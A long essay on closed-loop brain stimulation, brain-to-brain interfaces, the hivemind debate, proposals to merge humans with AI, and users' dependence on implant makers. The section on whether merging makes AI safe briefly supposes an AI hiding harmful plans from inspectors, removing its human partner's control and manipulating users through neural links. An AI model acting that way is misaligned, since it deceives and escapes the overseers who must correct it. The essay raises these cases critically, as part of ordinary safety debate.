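Deep brain stimulation is a common treatment for Parkinson's disease, which makes people slow, stiff and shaky. Surgeons place electrodes deep in the brain and connect them to a pulse generator under the skin. The usual version delivers the same stimulation all day, although symptoms vary with sleep and medication. Adaptive stimulation adjusts the current in a closed loop:

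1. The implant measures the local field potential, the combined electrical activity of the neurons around an electrode.
2. Software estimates the patient's state from the strength of a rhythm in that signal. It usually uses the beta rhythm, at about 13 to 30 cycles per second. As Cui, Choi and colleagues (2026) explain in *At home monitoring of chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation for Parkinson’s disease*, an exaggerated beta rhythm is associated with worse movement.
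3. The software compares the rhythm's strength with a target that a clinician has set.
4. If the rhythm is too strong, the implant raises the current. If it is weak enough, the implant lowers the current. The clinician also sets a minimum and a maximum.
5. The implant measures again. The new reading reflects the stimulation and anything else that has changed, such as a dose of medicine wearing off.

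Medtronic's *BrainSense™ and Adaptive DBS (aDBS)* describes two versions of the rule. With a single threshold, the current changes within milliseconds when the rhythm crosses it. With two thresholds, the current changes over minutes and stays steady while the rhythm is between them.

*Long-Term Personalized Adaptive Deep Brain Stimulation in Parkinson Disease* (2025) reports the main trial, ADAPT-PD. It enrolled 68 people already stable on continuous stimulation. After an adjustment period, those who tolerated both versions used each for 30 days, in random order and without knowing which was which. They kept diaries of their "on" time, when their symptoms were under control, and of dyskinesia, the involuntary movements that treatment can cause.

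Using a measure they added after the fact, the researchers counted adaptive stimulation as a success if a participant lost less than two hours a day of good "on" time compared with continuous stimulation. It succeeded for 91% of the 40 people who used two thresholds and 79% of the 35 who used one. The measure is lenient, since someone who lost an hour and a half of good movement every day would have counted as a success.

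On average, people using two thresholds gained 1.3 hours a day of good "on" time, from 12.3 to 13.6 hours. The single-threshold version added 0.6 hours, which Medtronic does not consider clinically meaningful. However, 23 of the 68 participants left before the evaluation, mostly because of screening criteria and personal reasons. The rest knew when they had switched from continuous to adaptive stimulation, and Medtronic accepts that the trial can't show that adaptive stimulation is better.

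A smaller study did make a blinded comparison. *Chronic adaptive deep brain stimulation versus conventional stimulation in Parkinson's disease* (2024) reports that four men had better movement and quality of life with adaptive stimulation than with carefully adjusted standard stimulation. Adaptive stimulation probably helps some patients, but a sample of four is too small to show how many.

### Who chooses the target

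Someone has to choose which brain signal a closed-loop device tracks, decide what level of it is desirable and programme the device to move the signal towards that level, because the loop itself doesn't determine which brain states are better. In ADAPT-PD, clinicians set the thresholds and current limits within the options that Medtronic's software offered.

In *Activity-dependent adaptive deep brain stimulation improves gait in Parkinson’s disease*, Scafa, de Seta and colleagues (2026) point out that doctors usually adjust stimulation to reduce stiffness, slowness and tremor. Those settings are often poor for walking, and may worsen balance or cause people to freeze mid-step. The researchers therefore built a system that detects whether a patient is sitting, standing or walking and adjusts the stimulation to suit.

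Louie, Balakid and colleagues (2026), in *Adaptive deep brain stimulation for dynamic gait control in Parkinson’s disease*, synchronised the stimulating current with each step. In each of five patients, they found a brain signal that marked the swing of the opposite leg. In one version of the treatment, the current rose from half to full strength during the swing and fell afterwards. Three patients tried this at home for 8 to 10 days, and neither they nor the researchers knew which setting was in use.

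Patients reported fewer falls than with continuous stimulation, but they were less likely to report that their stiffness had improved, and one froze more often. The estimate is very uncertain because there were only three patients, one of whom never fell under any setting. A doctor might keep the new setting or switch it off depending on whether they judged it by falls or by stiffness.

Patients may want something that neither measure captures. Of the 28 ADAPT-PD participants asked which version they preferred, 11 chose two thresholds and 10 chose one, even though two thresholds gave more hours of good movement on average. Patients can at least tell a doctor what they prefer and ask for a change. The loop would work the same way if a government that forced stimulation on people, or someone who had broken into the device, set its target.

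### Changes in mood and sense of self

Choosing a target is harder when the device treats mood. In 2021 researchers at the University of California, San Francisco, reported using a closed-loop device to treat a woman with severe depression. When the device detected activity that tended to accompany her symptoms in her amygdala, a region involved in emotion, it stimulated another region. Her depression improved. But low mood can be a reasonable response to bad news, and it isn't clear that such a device could distinguish grief from illness, or who should decide how much sadness to allow.

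Stimulation can also change mood unintentionally. In 2004 Albert Leentjens and colleagues described a 62-year-old Dutch man whose stimulator relieved his Parkinson's disease but made him manic. His doctors could not find a setting that gave him one effect without the other. They switched the stimulator off, which left him clear-headed but confined to bed, and asked him to choose whether to have it on. He chose to have it on, so that he could move, and to live in a psychiatric hospital because of the care he would need.

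His case also qualifies the claim that devices cannot write beliefs. Mania often makes people overconfident, including about money, so a stimulator that can't insert the belief that a car is affordable might still make someone much readier to believe it.

Researchers disagree about how common such changes are. Michael Schüpbach and colleagues interviewed 29 Parkinson's patients in Paris before and after surgery, and reported in 2006 that about two-thirds felt strange or unfamiliar to themselves afterwards. But Frédéric Gilbert and colleagues argued in 2018 that the ethics literature had exaggerated the problem, because many papers about changed personalities cited one another or a few striking cases and offered little first-hand evidence from patients.

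Both could be right, partly because they measure different things. After years of illness and a sudden recovery, people can feel unfamiliar to themselves without their personality having changed. Parkinson's disease itself affects mood, and so can the cuts in medication that doctors often make after surgery. The results also depend on whom researchers ask. Lewis, Maier and colleagues found in 2015 that caregivers noticed personality changes more often than patients did. The Dutch case shows that severe changes can happen, but we can't tell from a single case how often they do.

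Closed loops could make these changes harder to notice. A person on continuous stimulation can compare life before and after an adjustment, but if the current changes many times a day, they may not know whether they feel calm because of good news or because of the implant. The ADAPT-PD diaries would not have detected this, since they recorded movement and sleep, although participants also completed quality-of-life questionnaires.

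### Three people and a falling block

Two people's brains can be linked by combining a device that reads one with a device that stimulates the other. *A Direct Brain-to-Brain Interface in Humans* (Rao, Stocco and colleagues, 2014) describes the first such link, demonstrated in 2013. One person imagined moving a hand, an EEG cap detected the brain signal, and a magnetic coil over another person's motor cortex made that person's hand move. This was closer to remote control than to conversation, because the receiver didn't decide to move.

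In *BrainNet* (Jiang, Stocco and colleagues, 2019), 15 healthy people played a simplified version of Tetris in groups of three. In each round, the receiver had to decide whether to rotate a falling block but could not see the gap at the bottom of the screen. Two senders in other rooms could see the gap and advised the receiver through the link.

A sender answered yes by looking at a light flashing 17 times a second, or no by looking at one flashing 15 times a second. The visual cortex tends to follow the rhythm of a light a person is watching, so software could work out the answer by checking which frequency was stronger in the EEG over about ten seconds. If the answer was yes, a magnetic pulse to the receiver's visual cortex then made the receiver see a flash of light. A weaker pulse, which produced no flash, meant no. The second sender's answer arrived eight seconds after the first, and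 the screen showed the receiver whose answer was coming.

The receiver answered using the same kind of flashing lights. The senders could see the result and advise the receiver again before the block landed. On average, the groups got 13 of 16 blocks right (81.25%), compared with the 50% expected from guessing.

Each message carried at most one bit, the amount of information in a yes-or-no answer. A sender could therefore send at most six bits a minute, and fewer in practice because they had to wait for the receiver. T15's speech implant, at 56 words a minute, is far faster. BrainNet also required an EEG cap, a magnetic stimulator and a laboratory to send messages that the participants could have spoken aloud.

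The researchers' software randomly chose one sender in each group and reversed that person's answers, making them wrong on 10 of the 16 blocks. Receivers learned to trust the other sender, following that person's answers more as the game went on. Over the whole session, a receiver's decisions shared 0.34 bits of information with those of the reliable sender and 0.05 with those of the unreliable one, where 1 would mean perfect communication.

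Jiang and colleagues conclude that receivers learned whom to trust from information delivered directly to their brains. That is partly true, but the screen also labelled each sender's pulse and showed whether each block had fitted, so receivers could learn by noticing whose advice turned out to be right. The trend appeared only when the researchers pooled the five groups, so the experiment doesn't establish that each receiver learned whom to trust.

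The groups also scored lower than their reliable senders did alone, on a measure that accounts for both missed and unnecessary rotations. Linking brains may still be useful, because the receivers couldn't see the gap and needed advice from somebody. But the experiment gives no evidence that several linked brains make better decisions than one well-informed person.

BrainNet has had few successors. *Toward 6G-enabled Brain Computer Interfaces* (2026), a survey of how future mobile networks might carry brain signals, still uses it as an example of linked human brains.

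### The computer between the brains

These links all pass through a computer, although people often call them "direct". *Multi-Person Brain-To-Brain Interfaces* (Hildt, 2019) divides such a link into a part that turns one person's brain signals into computer commands and a part that delivers commands to another person's brain. Software between the two parts determines what counts as a message, whom it reaches and how strongly it affects the result.

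In BrainNet, the software also changed the messages. An unreliable sender could look at the correct light and have the EEG decoded correctly, but the receiver would still get the opposite answer. The receiver could not tell whether the sender had made a mistake or the software had changed the answer, and would presumably have blamed the sender.

Animal experiments make the weighting explicit. Ramakrishnan, Ifft and colleagues (2015), in *Computing Arm Movements with a Monkey Brainet*, connected two or three monkeys to one virtual arm. In one arrangement, two monkeys contributed equally to its horizontal and vertical movement. In another, one monkey controlled the horizontal movement and the other the vertical. For two monkeys sharing a direction, the arrangement amounts to

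movement = w₁ × (monkey 1's signal) + w₂ × (monkey 2's signal)

with both weights set to one half. The monkeys became better coordinated with practice, but the researchers chose the weights. If they had set w₂ to zero, the second monkey could have kept trying and had no effect.

A brain can contribute to a task without its owner knowing what the task is. Jiang and colleagues describe an earlier experiment that linked the brains of several rats to solve problems, including forecasting the weather using data from a local airport. The rats knew nothing about the weather or about one another's part in the work.

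BrainNet's server was built for one game, but the researchers suggest that a cloud server could connect brains worldwide. The cloud server's operator would control the weights for everyone who used it. People could learn which senders to trust, as they did in BrainNet, but would find it much harder to learn whether to trust the server, because every message would come through it.

### The case for a hivemind

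The philosophers Danaher and Petersen argue in *In Defence of the Hivemind Society* that it could be good to live in a society where improved technology let people share thoughts and experiences in detail. They use "hivemind" broadly for any group of people who together form an additional agent that matters morally, and narrowly for a group whose members have dissolved into it and no longer matter separately. They see the difference as one of degree.

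Members of a group can unite by sharing beliefs, goals and plans, as a close couple or a well-run company does to some extent. They can also unite by sharing experiences, so that in some sense they see or feel the same thing. Nobody has achieved shared experience with a brain link. A BrainNet receiver saw a flash when a sender chose yes, but did not see what the sender was seeing.

Danaher and Petersen first argue that people should be willing to consider that individualism may be mistaken, because moral views have changed enormously over history and many societies have put less emphasis on the individual than modern Western ones do. This argument is reasonable but limited, since it supports being open to almost any unfamiliar way of life, including bad ones.

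They give four reasons to want a hivemind. It could allow a deeper intimacy than two separate minds can achieve. It could solve problems too large for one person, as research teams already do. It could make people less selfish, since members would no longer draw a sharp line between their own interests and others'. And it could give life meaning by making people part of something larger that might outlive them.

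The argument from intimacy is probably the strongest, because ordinary communication leaves people partly hidden from each other. Danaher and Petersen consider the objection that intimacy needs two separate people. They reply that partial union could preserve some separateness, and they also doubt that separateness is essential. The problem-solving argument is weaker, because research teams succeed without merging their members' minds, and better ways of sharing data or checking each other's work might bring most of the same benefits.

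### Individuality, responsibility and exit

One objection is that people can't simply give up being individuals. The philosopher Christine Korsgaard argues that a person has to act as one agent because they have one body. Someone who wants both to stay in bed and to go to work can do only one, so they need a single point of view from which to decide. Danaher and Petersen reply that this need depends on current technology, as Korsgaard accepts. They add that some people, including many Buddhists, already reject the idea of a lasting self, and that a hivemind could itself be a larger individual.

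These replies show that a hivemind is conceivable, but they do less to show that an existing person should want to join one. The larger individual might have a wonderful life, but that is little comfort to someone who would not survive joining.

Danaher and Petersen also discuss the objection that societies which put the group first, such as communist states, have caused terrible suffering. They reply that those regimes had other aims and forced people to take part, and they insist that joining a hivemind must be voluntary.

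Critics might question whether anyone could validly consent to joining a hivemind, comparing it to agreeing to become a slave. Danaher and Petersen answer that slavery is terrible partly because a slave remains a separate person and has lost their freedom. Members of a partial hivemind would still be individuals and should be free to leave. In a complete hivemind, no individual would remain to be enslaved, so joining would be more like choosing to die, which Danaher and Petersen think a person can sometimes do rationally.

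The reply is strongest for the two extremes. In between, a person might be separate enough to suffer but unable to leave easily, because they have stored memories in the shared system or come to rely on other members to make decisions. A formal right to withdraw would then protect them much less than it seems to.

They write less about responsibility, although they list it among the virtues that individualism supports. Lyreskog, an ethicist who studies linked minds, expects such technology to challenge existing ideas of agency and responsibility. If a group using BrainNet rotates a block the wrong way, for example, the fault could lie with a sender who looked at the wrong light, a receiver who trusted the wrong person or software that reversed the answer.

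Danaher and Petersen's idea of a larger individual suggests that the hivemind itself could be responsible, much as a company can be. But courts can also hold a company's directors responsible, because documents and witnesses help show who decided what. A partly merged group would need records of what each member contributed and what the software did to each contribution. Without those records, members could blame the group for their own choices, and an operator could blame the members for what its software did.

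Danaher and Petersen advise people to try moderate forms of union before doing anything irreversible. This is sensible, but a trial would be informative only if people could still judge it independently afterwards. If the link changed what they wanted, their wish to stay connected would be weak evidence that joining had been good for them. The Dutch patient's doctors faced a similar problem and asked him to decide with his stimulator off. People who tried a brain link could disconnect for a while before deciding whether to go back.

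## Would a faster link let people keep up with AI?

Danaher and Petersen think people might join minds for intimacy or meaning. The best-known arguments for joining with AI are more about survival. Elon Musk and Sam Altman both expect machines to outthink people, and have argued that people should therefore become part of the machines.

### The case for merging

The idea is older than Neuralink or Merge Labs. In 2005, the futurist Ray Kurzweil predicted that AI would reach human level around 2029 and that humans and computers would essentially merge around 2045 (Fortune, 2026).

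The blogger Tim Urban gave the fullest account of Musk's version of the argument in 2017, in Wait But Why's *Neuralink and the Brain's Magical Future*. Musk told him that people with phones and laptops are already cyborgs, but badly connected ones. Computers can show people a lot at once, while people answer by speaking or tapping with two thumbs. Musk argued that if people answer too slowly, AI systems will carry on without them, leaving humans useless or, at best, kept like house cats.

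Musk thinks that with a fast enough link, an AI system could become a third layer of the brain, on top of the limbic system (which handles emotions and drives) and the cortex. Its ideas would feel like the person's own. He also thinks this would be safer, because an AI system that is part of someone is less likely to turn on them.

Altman's blog post "The Merge", also from 2017, concerns conflict more than speed. He argued that two species will fight if both want to dominate, so people and AI should form "one team where all members care about the well-being of everyone else" (quoted in The Debrief). Otherwise, in his view, humanity might be only a "bootloader" for digital intelligence, like the small program that starts a computer and then hands over control. According to Dazed, he thought the merge had already begun with phones.

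In *The “Merge” With AI Has Already Begun* (2026), the philosopher Émile Torres, a critic of the idea, traces Altman's statements about merging with AI, which range from close friendship with a chatbot to uploading a brain to the cloud. This range makes the proposal hard to assess. Anyone can befriend a chatbot today, but the person and the chatbot remain separate, and nobody knows how to upload a brain.

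Altman has recently described a more gradual change. He wrote in 2025 that "the merge happens slowly", and in May 2026 that OpenAI wants to build tools that elevate people, not entities that replace them. Merge Labs, which he co-founded, wants to "maximize human ability, agency, and experience", according to Bloomberg's *Altman’s Merge Raises $252 Million to Link Brains and Computers* (2026). Improving people's lives is an easier promise to keep than enabling them to match AI. Musk says that biological intelligence will soon make up less than 1% of all intelligence on Earth. If he is right, a faster link would have to do a great deal to keep people relevant.

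His timetable has also slipped. In 2017 he thought people without disabilities could use the technology in about 8 to 10 years, depending on regulators and on how well it worked in patients. Nearly ten years later, Neuralink's implant is still in trials with patients.

The case for merging combines three claims, each of which could be true without the others: that the link between people and computers is the bottleneck, that a faster link would keep people useful, and that joining with an AI system would align it with them (make it pursue what they want).

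### How fast people think

*The Unbearable Slowness of Being* (Zheng and Meister, 2024) estimates that people perceive, think and act at about 10 bits per second. Ten bits, or ten yes-or-no answers, can pick out one option from about a thousand. Meister told The Transmitter that what a typist types in the next second could be any one of roughly a thousand different strings of letters.

The calculation for typing is simple. An advanced typist writes 120 words a minute, or two a second. English is so predictable that each character carries only about one bit, which gives

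2 words per second × 5 characters per word × 1 bit per character = 10 bits per second

Zheng and Meister ignore anything that doesn't affect the task, such as how hard the typist hits a key. Speech at 160 words a minute comes to about 13 bits per second.

Typing and speaking both use muscles, so we can't tell from these numbers whether the muscles or the mind is slow. Memory contests are better evidence. In Speed Cards, contestants look through a shuffled pack and later recall the order. The world record holder in 2018 memorised the pack in 12.74 seconds. A pack has about 2²²⁶ possible orders, so the champion took in about 18 bits per second. Recall began five minutes after the contestants first saw the cards, so slow speech or fingers can't explain the result. In another contest, the record holder memorised 1,467 binary digits in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second, and had 15 minutes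 to write them down.

Zheng and Meister also collect some higher estimates, including 30 to 50 bits per second for recognising objects. Results also depend on what researchers count. *What Needs to be Known in Order to Perform a Meaningful Scientific Comparison* (2025) cites estimates for speech of 39 bits per second at the level of sounds and 13 at the level of words. Ten bits per second is therefore a rough figure, but even 50 is tiny beside the millions that a home internet connection carries.

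A chart by the neuroscientist Moran Cerf in Urban's own article gives a similar figure for thinking, 30 bits per second. If that is right, a perfect link would be only two or three times as fast as speech, but Musk told Urban that a neural interface should improve output by "many orders of magnitude".

The link more clearly limits patients. By the typing calculation, T15, the man with ALS who speaks through an implant at 56 words a minute, communicates at a little under 5 bits per second. A better implant might double or triple that. Someone who can already speak and type has much less to gain.

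Sending information into the brain faster would probably help even less. Zheng and Meister estimate that the cells used for colour vision in one eye can transmit about 1.6 billion bits per second, of which a person uses perhaps one in 100 million. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a related argument in chapter 2 of *Superintelligence*, his 2014 book on machines that surpass people. He wrote that human thinking is limited by how quickly the brain can make sense of data, and that more data would not change this.

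Bostrom also considered sending meanings directly, without words or pictures for the brain to interpret. He objected that each brain represents concepts in its own way, so translating between a brain and a computer might require an AI system about as capable as a person.

In *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?*, the biomedical engineer Boxuan Jiang (2026) sees a similar problem with uploading physical skills. A pianist's brain activity suits that pianist's hands, muscles and hearing, so copying it into someone with different hands would not make them a pianist. Jiang thinks stimulation might speed up practice but does not expect it to replace practice. He leaves open whether a device could write facts or abstract ideas into the brain.

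### Is the mind richer than its output?

Many people feel that they have far more in their heads than they can say. Zheng and Meister call this "the Musk illusion". In their view, a person could do any of about a thousand things in the next second, and so feels able to do them all at once, but can only do one at a time. They predict that Musk's brain would communicate with a computer at about 10 bits per second, and say he might as well use a telephone.

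Other neuroscientists mostly accept the estimate for conscious thought. Britton Sauerbrei told The New York Times (2024) that the total would be vastly higher if it included the unconscious signals people use to stand, walk or recover from a stumble, but he found the argument about conscious tasks "pretty airtight". His objection matters for controlling a robotic body, but less for discussing a business plan with an AI system.

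Jiang points out that all the measurements come from people using their natural bodies, which doesn't rule out a faster stream of plans or ideas inside the brain. An implant might detect some of it. But a word active in the brain may be one the person is reading, rejecting or trying not to say. The more of this activity a device detects, the more the person has to check before the device can treat it as a message. Jiang therefore expects large early gains from better interfaces and much smaller ones later.

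Musk's better argument is that words are a poor fit for some thoughts. His example is a bouquet of flowers, which he can picture clearly but would need many words to describe. A witness to a crime has the same difficulty with a face. In principle, 33 bits are enough to single out one person among eight billion, and conveying them at 10 bits per second would take about three seconds. Yet a witness can spend an hour with a police artist and still get a poor likeness. An interface that let people communicate pictures directly could save them a lot of time without making them think any faster.

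A faster link would still need many electrodes. Matt Angle of Paradromics explains why in *The Speed of Human Thought, and Its Implications for Brain-Computer Interfaces*. A number plate contains only a few characters, but a speed camera needs a detailed photograph to read them. Similarly, a device may have to record a great deal of brain activity to find the few bits that matter. Although Angle sells implants with many electrodes, his argument for detailed recording is sound. However, it gives no reason to expect faster thought.

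The neuroscientist Anthony Zador told Scientific American that neural engineering may never get past the limit. He may be right, but nobody knows why people can pursue only one train of thought at a time, which Meister calls a deep mystery. Until someone explains it, we can't rule out a device that raises the limit. It would have to change how the brain thinks, which is much harder than connecting the brain to a computer.

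### A task that takes 85 seconds

Suppose someone asks an AI system to help with a letter. They spend 60 seconds thinking about what they want and 20 seconds typing it, and the system takes 5 seconds to answer. The table shows what happens when one part gets faster.

| Change | Thinking | Typing or sending | Machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 60 s | 20 s | 5 s | 85 s |
| Link ten times faster | 60 s | 2 s | 5 s | 67 s |
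| Instant link | 60 s | 0 s | 5 s | 65 s |
| Machine ten times faster | 60 s | 20 s | 0.5 s | 80.5 s |
| Thinking twice as fast | 30 s | 20 s | 5 s | 55 s |

A link ten times faster saves 18 seconds. An instant link saves only two more, because the person spends almost all the remaining time thinking. It would let them do about 31% more of these tasks in a day, which would be useful, but many people would not have brain surgery for that gain.

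The example can overstate the link's benefit, because people often think while they type, and an instant link would then save less than 20 seconds. In other tasks it could save much more. Someone adjusting a drawing might think for 5 seconds, spend 20 describing the change and wait 5 for the result. An instant link would cut the total from 30 seconds to 10. Quick results might also help them think, because they could try an idea instead of working out in advance whether it was good.

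Now suppose a later AI system can do the whole letter by itself in 5 seconds, including the thinking. A person with a perfect link still takes 65 seconds, so the AI alone is 13 times as fast. *Brain-Computer Interfaces and AI Alignment*, by the blogger niplav, makes the general point that once an AI system is better than people at most of a task, the person slows the team down, and systems without people may outcompete the team.

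A one-off gain also disappears as machines improve. In niplav's example, a link makes people twice as effective at supervising AI, and the advantage is gone once the AI becomes twice as capable. More generally, if a link multiplies a person's speed by c and machines double in speed every d years, the machines cancel the gain after

d × log₂ c years

Zheng and Meister assume that computing power doubles every two years. At that rate, machines would cancel the 31% gain in about nine months. Even a hundredfold gain would last only about 13 years. Musk could reply that people might keep upgrading their links, but once the link is instant, any further gain would have to come from upgrading the person.

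Urban pointed out to Musk that computers would still think far faster than people, even with a better link. Musk agreed that a better link would not solve everything, but called it "directionally correct". This is a fair defence of building better interfaces, but it doesn't show that they would help enough to keep people from becoming like house cats to AI, or that they are the best use of the money. Bostrom argued that healthy people could get most of the benefits of an implant from computers outside the body, with less risk and expense.

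People may also be useful without communicating quickly. A chief executive who types slowly can still direct thousands of employees with a few emails a day. The Hyperdimensional essay *Humanity's Next Leap* imagines everyone running the equivalent of a huge company staffed by AI, where success depends largely on choosing good goals. Giving a goal takes very few bits, but checking the work is harder because the person has to understand it. An implant that delivers a report instantly does not make the report easier to understand.

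### Does joining with an AI system make it safe?

A fast AI system that is well connected to its user could still pursue the wrong things. niplav, who claims no expertise in neuroscience or alignment research, looked for a clear public explanation of how merging would prevent this and didn't find one. Most proposals were ways for people and computers to interact faster. Someone at a keyboard can already give an AI system instructions, rate its answers and inspect its workings. An implant might let them do more of this, and niplav accepts that quantity can matter, but the implant gives them no new kind of control. If a system can hide a harmful plan from a careful inspector, inspecting it faster may not reveal the plan.

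Joining could also give the system a reason to get rid of its human part. If an AI system tries to achieve some goal as fully as possible, a human partner who wants something else and can overrule it would make it less likely to succeed. The system would therefore be better able to achieve its goal if it could remove the partner's control. Merging would be safe only if the system already shared the person's goals, and the safety would then come from those shared goals rather than from the merge.

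This depends on the system behaving like a single-minded maximiser, and real AI systems may not. A system with weaker or more mixed goals might tolerate being overruled. But Musk and Altman offer merging as protection against AI systems that might otherwise act against people, so it also has to work with systems that would not tolerate being overruled.

Musk's comparison with the brain doesn't solve this. People manage even though their cortex and limbic system often disagree, but niplav objects that the limbic system is not a smarter rival with goals of its own. The two parts also share a body, so neither can survive the other's death, whereas an AI system in a data centre could keep running after its user died.

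A two-way link could even make things worse by making people easier to manipulate. People have long experience of resisting manipulation through speech, but none of resisting it through signals sent straight to their neurons. Today's stimulators are too crude to plant an idea, but thinking jointly with an AI would require much better ones, which would also make manipulation easier. A device that only reads the brain would avoid this danger, though an AI could still use what it learned about its user to persuade them in ordinary ways.

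Joining humans and AI into a single team, as Altman pictures, might not protect the humans. When two companies merge, the staff of the weaker one can still lose their jobs. Torres adds that the rich might keep the merge for themselves. That may not happen, since new technology often gets cheaper, but a merge open to only a few people would do little to protect everyone else.

Musk also wants billions of people to have their own AI extensions, so that no one person or system could dominate the rest. That is a sensible aim, but achieving it depends much more on who controls the AI systems than on how people connect to them. People using independent AI systems on their phones would be better protected than people whose implants all connect to one company's model.

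### Better reasons to build a link

The best reply to these objections is that an interface might improve thinking itself. In the letter example, thinking twice as fast saves 30 seconds, more than an instant link can save. niplav suggests that a device might let people hold about eleven items in mind instead of seven, or remember more reliably. Hyperdimensional compares AI with writing, which let people look at their own thoughts and build longer chains of reasoning. Writing is usually slower than talking, so higher bandwidth can't explain its great benefit.

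This kind of enhancement could matter a lot, but there is little evidence for it. Memory implants tested in epilepsy patients helped some people recognise pictures but made others worse at it, and nobody has shown that an implant can improve reasoning in healthy people. Enhancement might not help with AI safety either, because the people building more powerful AI could use the same devices. Hyperdimensional says that augmentation is probably the only way to keep up with AI, but that nobody knows whether it would be enough.

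Brain recordings might also help AI systems learn what people value. People often struggle to explain their preferences, and they know how to do many things they can't put into words. An AI system could suggest several outcomes and use a person's brain activity, along with what they say, to learn which one they prefer. The person might also follow the system's reasoning as it happens and object to a bad step.

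This is more promising than a full merge because it only requires reading brain activity, perhaps from a modest number of volunteers. But niplav doubts that the brain stores values separately from habits and plans. A quick reaction can also differ from a considered judgement. Someone may enjoy flattery but not want an adviser who flatters them, so developers would have to ask people what they think as well as measure how they react.

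There are also reasons to build a link other than keeping up with AI. Angle imagines a game in which a player throws a basketball into the left hoop when a screen shows a cat, and into the right hoop when it shows a dog. Each choice carries one bit of information. A paralysed player could make the choice with a very simple implant and have a robot throw the ball, but would miss most of the fun. An interface that restored the feeling of playing would be valuable even if the player made no more decisions than before. An interface could also be valuable for giving people new senses, or for letting them share a picture that is hard to describe.

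Almost none of the objections in this section apply to this argument, since it doesn't require people to think faster or to control a stronger machine. It also gives them no reason to hurry. Musk told Urban that people need a merged interface before digital superintelligence gets too far ahead, but someone who wants richer experience can wait until the surgery is safer or no longer needed.

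## How users come to depend on an implant and its maker

An implant needs years of maintenance. Batteries run down, wires break and software goes out of date, and often only the maker can fix these problems. Users also adapt to their devices, whose software adapts to them in turn. These ties make it harder to give up the implant or leave its maker, though some are much stronger than others.

### Getting an implant out

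Removing an implant takes another operation, which can get riskier with time. Kouvas, Coenen and colleagues report in *Building resilience when neural implants are abandoned* that Neuralink's leaders think surgeons may be able to remove its electrodes in the first three months, before scar tissue forms. After that, the threads become embedded in the brain. Devices that don't penetrate the brain should be easier to remove. Dong, a Chinese patient whose electrodes sat above the dura, the brain's outer membrane, could still write his name after his implant was removed.

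Some users will need their implants removed even if the maker stays in business. *Ethical, legal, and sociocultural considerations in neural device explantation* (Vooijs, Bassil and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 100 publications, most of them about deep brain stimulators. Infection was the most common reason for removal, and 44 of the publications reported hardware faults such as broken cables or sudden battery failure. A few people with Parkinson's disease became dangerously ill after losing their stimulators. Their bodies could no longer regulate heart rate and blood pressure properly, and some nearly died.

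Switching to another device is also expensive. *Neural Implants* (Saver and Saver, 2026) cites an estimate of $40,000 for replacing an obsolete spinal cord stimulator. Removal alone can cost much less, but it leaves the patient without a device. The Chinese province of Hubei lists a price of 3,139 yuan (roughly $430) for taking out a brain implant, according to *Consent in flux* (Zhao and Lin, 2026). Leaving in an implant that no longer works avoids surgery, but it can interfere with medical scans and future implants, according to a *Nature* feature quoted in *What do you do when your neurological-implant company goes under?* (Guild of Scientific Troubadours, 2022).

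### What the user and the decoder learn

People can get used to a brain-controlled device quickly. Zhao and Lin quote a woman called Nicole, who learned to control a robotic arm with her brain. By about the second day of training, she was saying "I moved my arm" instead of talking about moving the robotic arm. Another user got cross with himself, not the machine, when it carried out a wrong command. These accounts don't show how much the users' brains had changed. But someone who loses a device can no longer use the skill they practised with it, and would presumably need to practise again with a different device.

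Decoders are also trained for individual users. T15's speech decoder was trained on his own sentences, and NeuroVista, an American company that made a seizure-warning implant, built a separate algorithm for each patient from recordings of that patient's brain. A decoder trained on one implant is unlikely to work with another, even in the same person, because the new electrodes will pick up different neurons. Without its decoder, an implant would still record brain activity, but the user couldn't do anything with the recordings.

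This tie is weaker than it sounds, at least for speech. T15's first decoder worked well with a small vocabulary after 30 minutes of training data, so a new company could probably build him a useful decoder within days if the implant's maker gave it access to the raw signals.

Decoders also need regular recalibration because brain recordings drift. *First UK patient uses thought to control computer hours after Neuralink implant* (UCLH Biomedical Research Centre) reports that Paul, the first British person to receive a Neuralink implant, was working on his calibration every day soon after surgery and exploring uses for the device with the company's engineers. *UC Davis brain implant lets ALS patient speak with 99% accuracy* (Constantin, 2026) reports that T15's system retrains itself in the background and that he uses it without researchers present. He therefore doesn't need a technician every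 day, but he still needs somebody to maintain the software.

Saver and Saver point out that for other implants, even changing a battery or adjusting the settings can require specially trained staff, whereas most hospitals with a cardiology department can look after a pacemaker. Users can lose this help even if no company fails, for example when the lead researcher moves to another university or the nearest specialist is outside the user's insurance network.

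### Software and parts that only the maker has

A working implant can become useless if nobody has the software to adjust it. Autonomic Technologies made a stimulator for cluster headaches, which are extremely painful. When the company collapsed at the end of 2019, more than 700 users and their doctors lost access to the software needed to recalibrate it. No other implant for the condition was on the market. One user, White, used his medical training to find a migraine drug that suppressed his headaches, but only at three times the recommended dose. Saver and Saver report that users regained access to the software after another company bought the rights and the FDA gave the device "breakthrough" status, which speeds up review.

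Kouvas and colleagues list other makers that closed or stopped supporting their implants:

| Maker | Purpose of the implant | Users | What happened |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeuroControl | Hand movement after spinal injury | More than 250 | Closed in 2001 |
| NeuroVista | Seizure warnings | 15 | Bankrupt in 2013 |
| Nuvectra | Pain relief | More than 3,000 | Bankrupt in 2019 |
| Retina Implant | Sight | 38 | Closed in 2019 |
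| Second Sight | Sight | About 350 | Laid off most staff in 2020 |
| Stimwave | Pain relief | Thousands | Bankrupt in 2022 |

Only NeuroVista's device recorded from the brain, so most of this evidence comes from other kinds of implant. These users are also a small minority. Drew writes in *Abandoned* that hundreds of thousands of people benefit from implanted neurotechnology every day. But many of those people have long-established devices, such as cochlear implants, while most brain-computer interfaces come from young companies that have yet to make a profit from them.

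Users can feel trapped even while the company that made their implant is still in business. Cavuoto, the editor of Neurotech Reports, quotes an implant user called Ellis who fears that one day she won't be able to get a new battery. "I don’t have the option to select a different device," she says. She also worries about hackers, and an abandoned device is more exposed to them because it no longer gets security updates.

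The computer connected to an implant is easier to replace than the implant itself. Shryock (2026) reports in *FDA expands device compatibility for Paradromics' brain-computer interface* that in August 2026 the FDA allowed people in Paradromics' trial to connect their own laptops, tablets and phones without separate approval for each device. The connection still runs through Paradromics' Convey system, however.

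### Second Sight

Second Sight's Argus II, an eye implant, gave blind people crude vision. Barbara Campbell had used hers for four years when it beeped and shut down as she changed trains in New York. She was about to go down some stairs when the patches of light and dark she had been able to see vanished, according to Science Friday.

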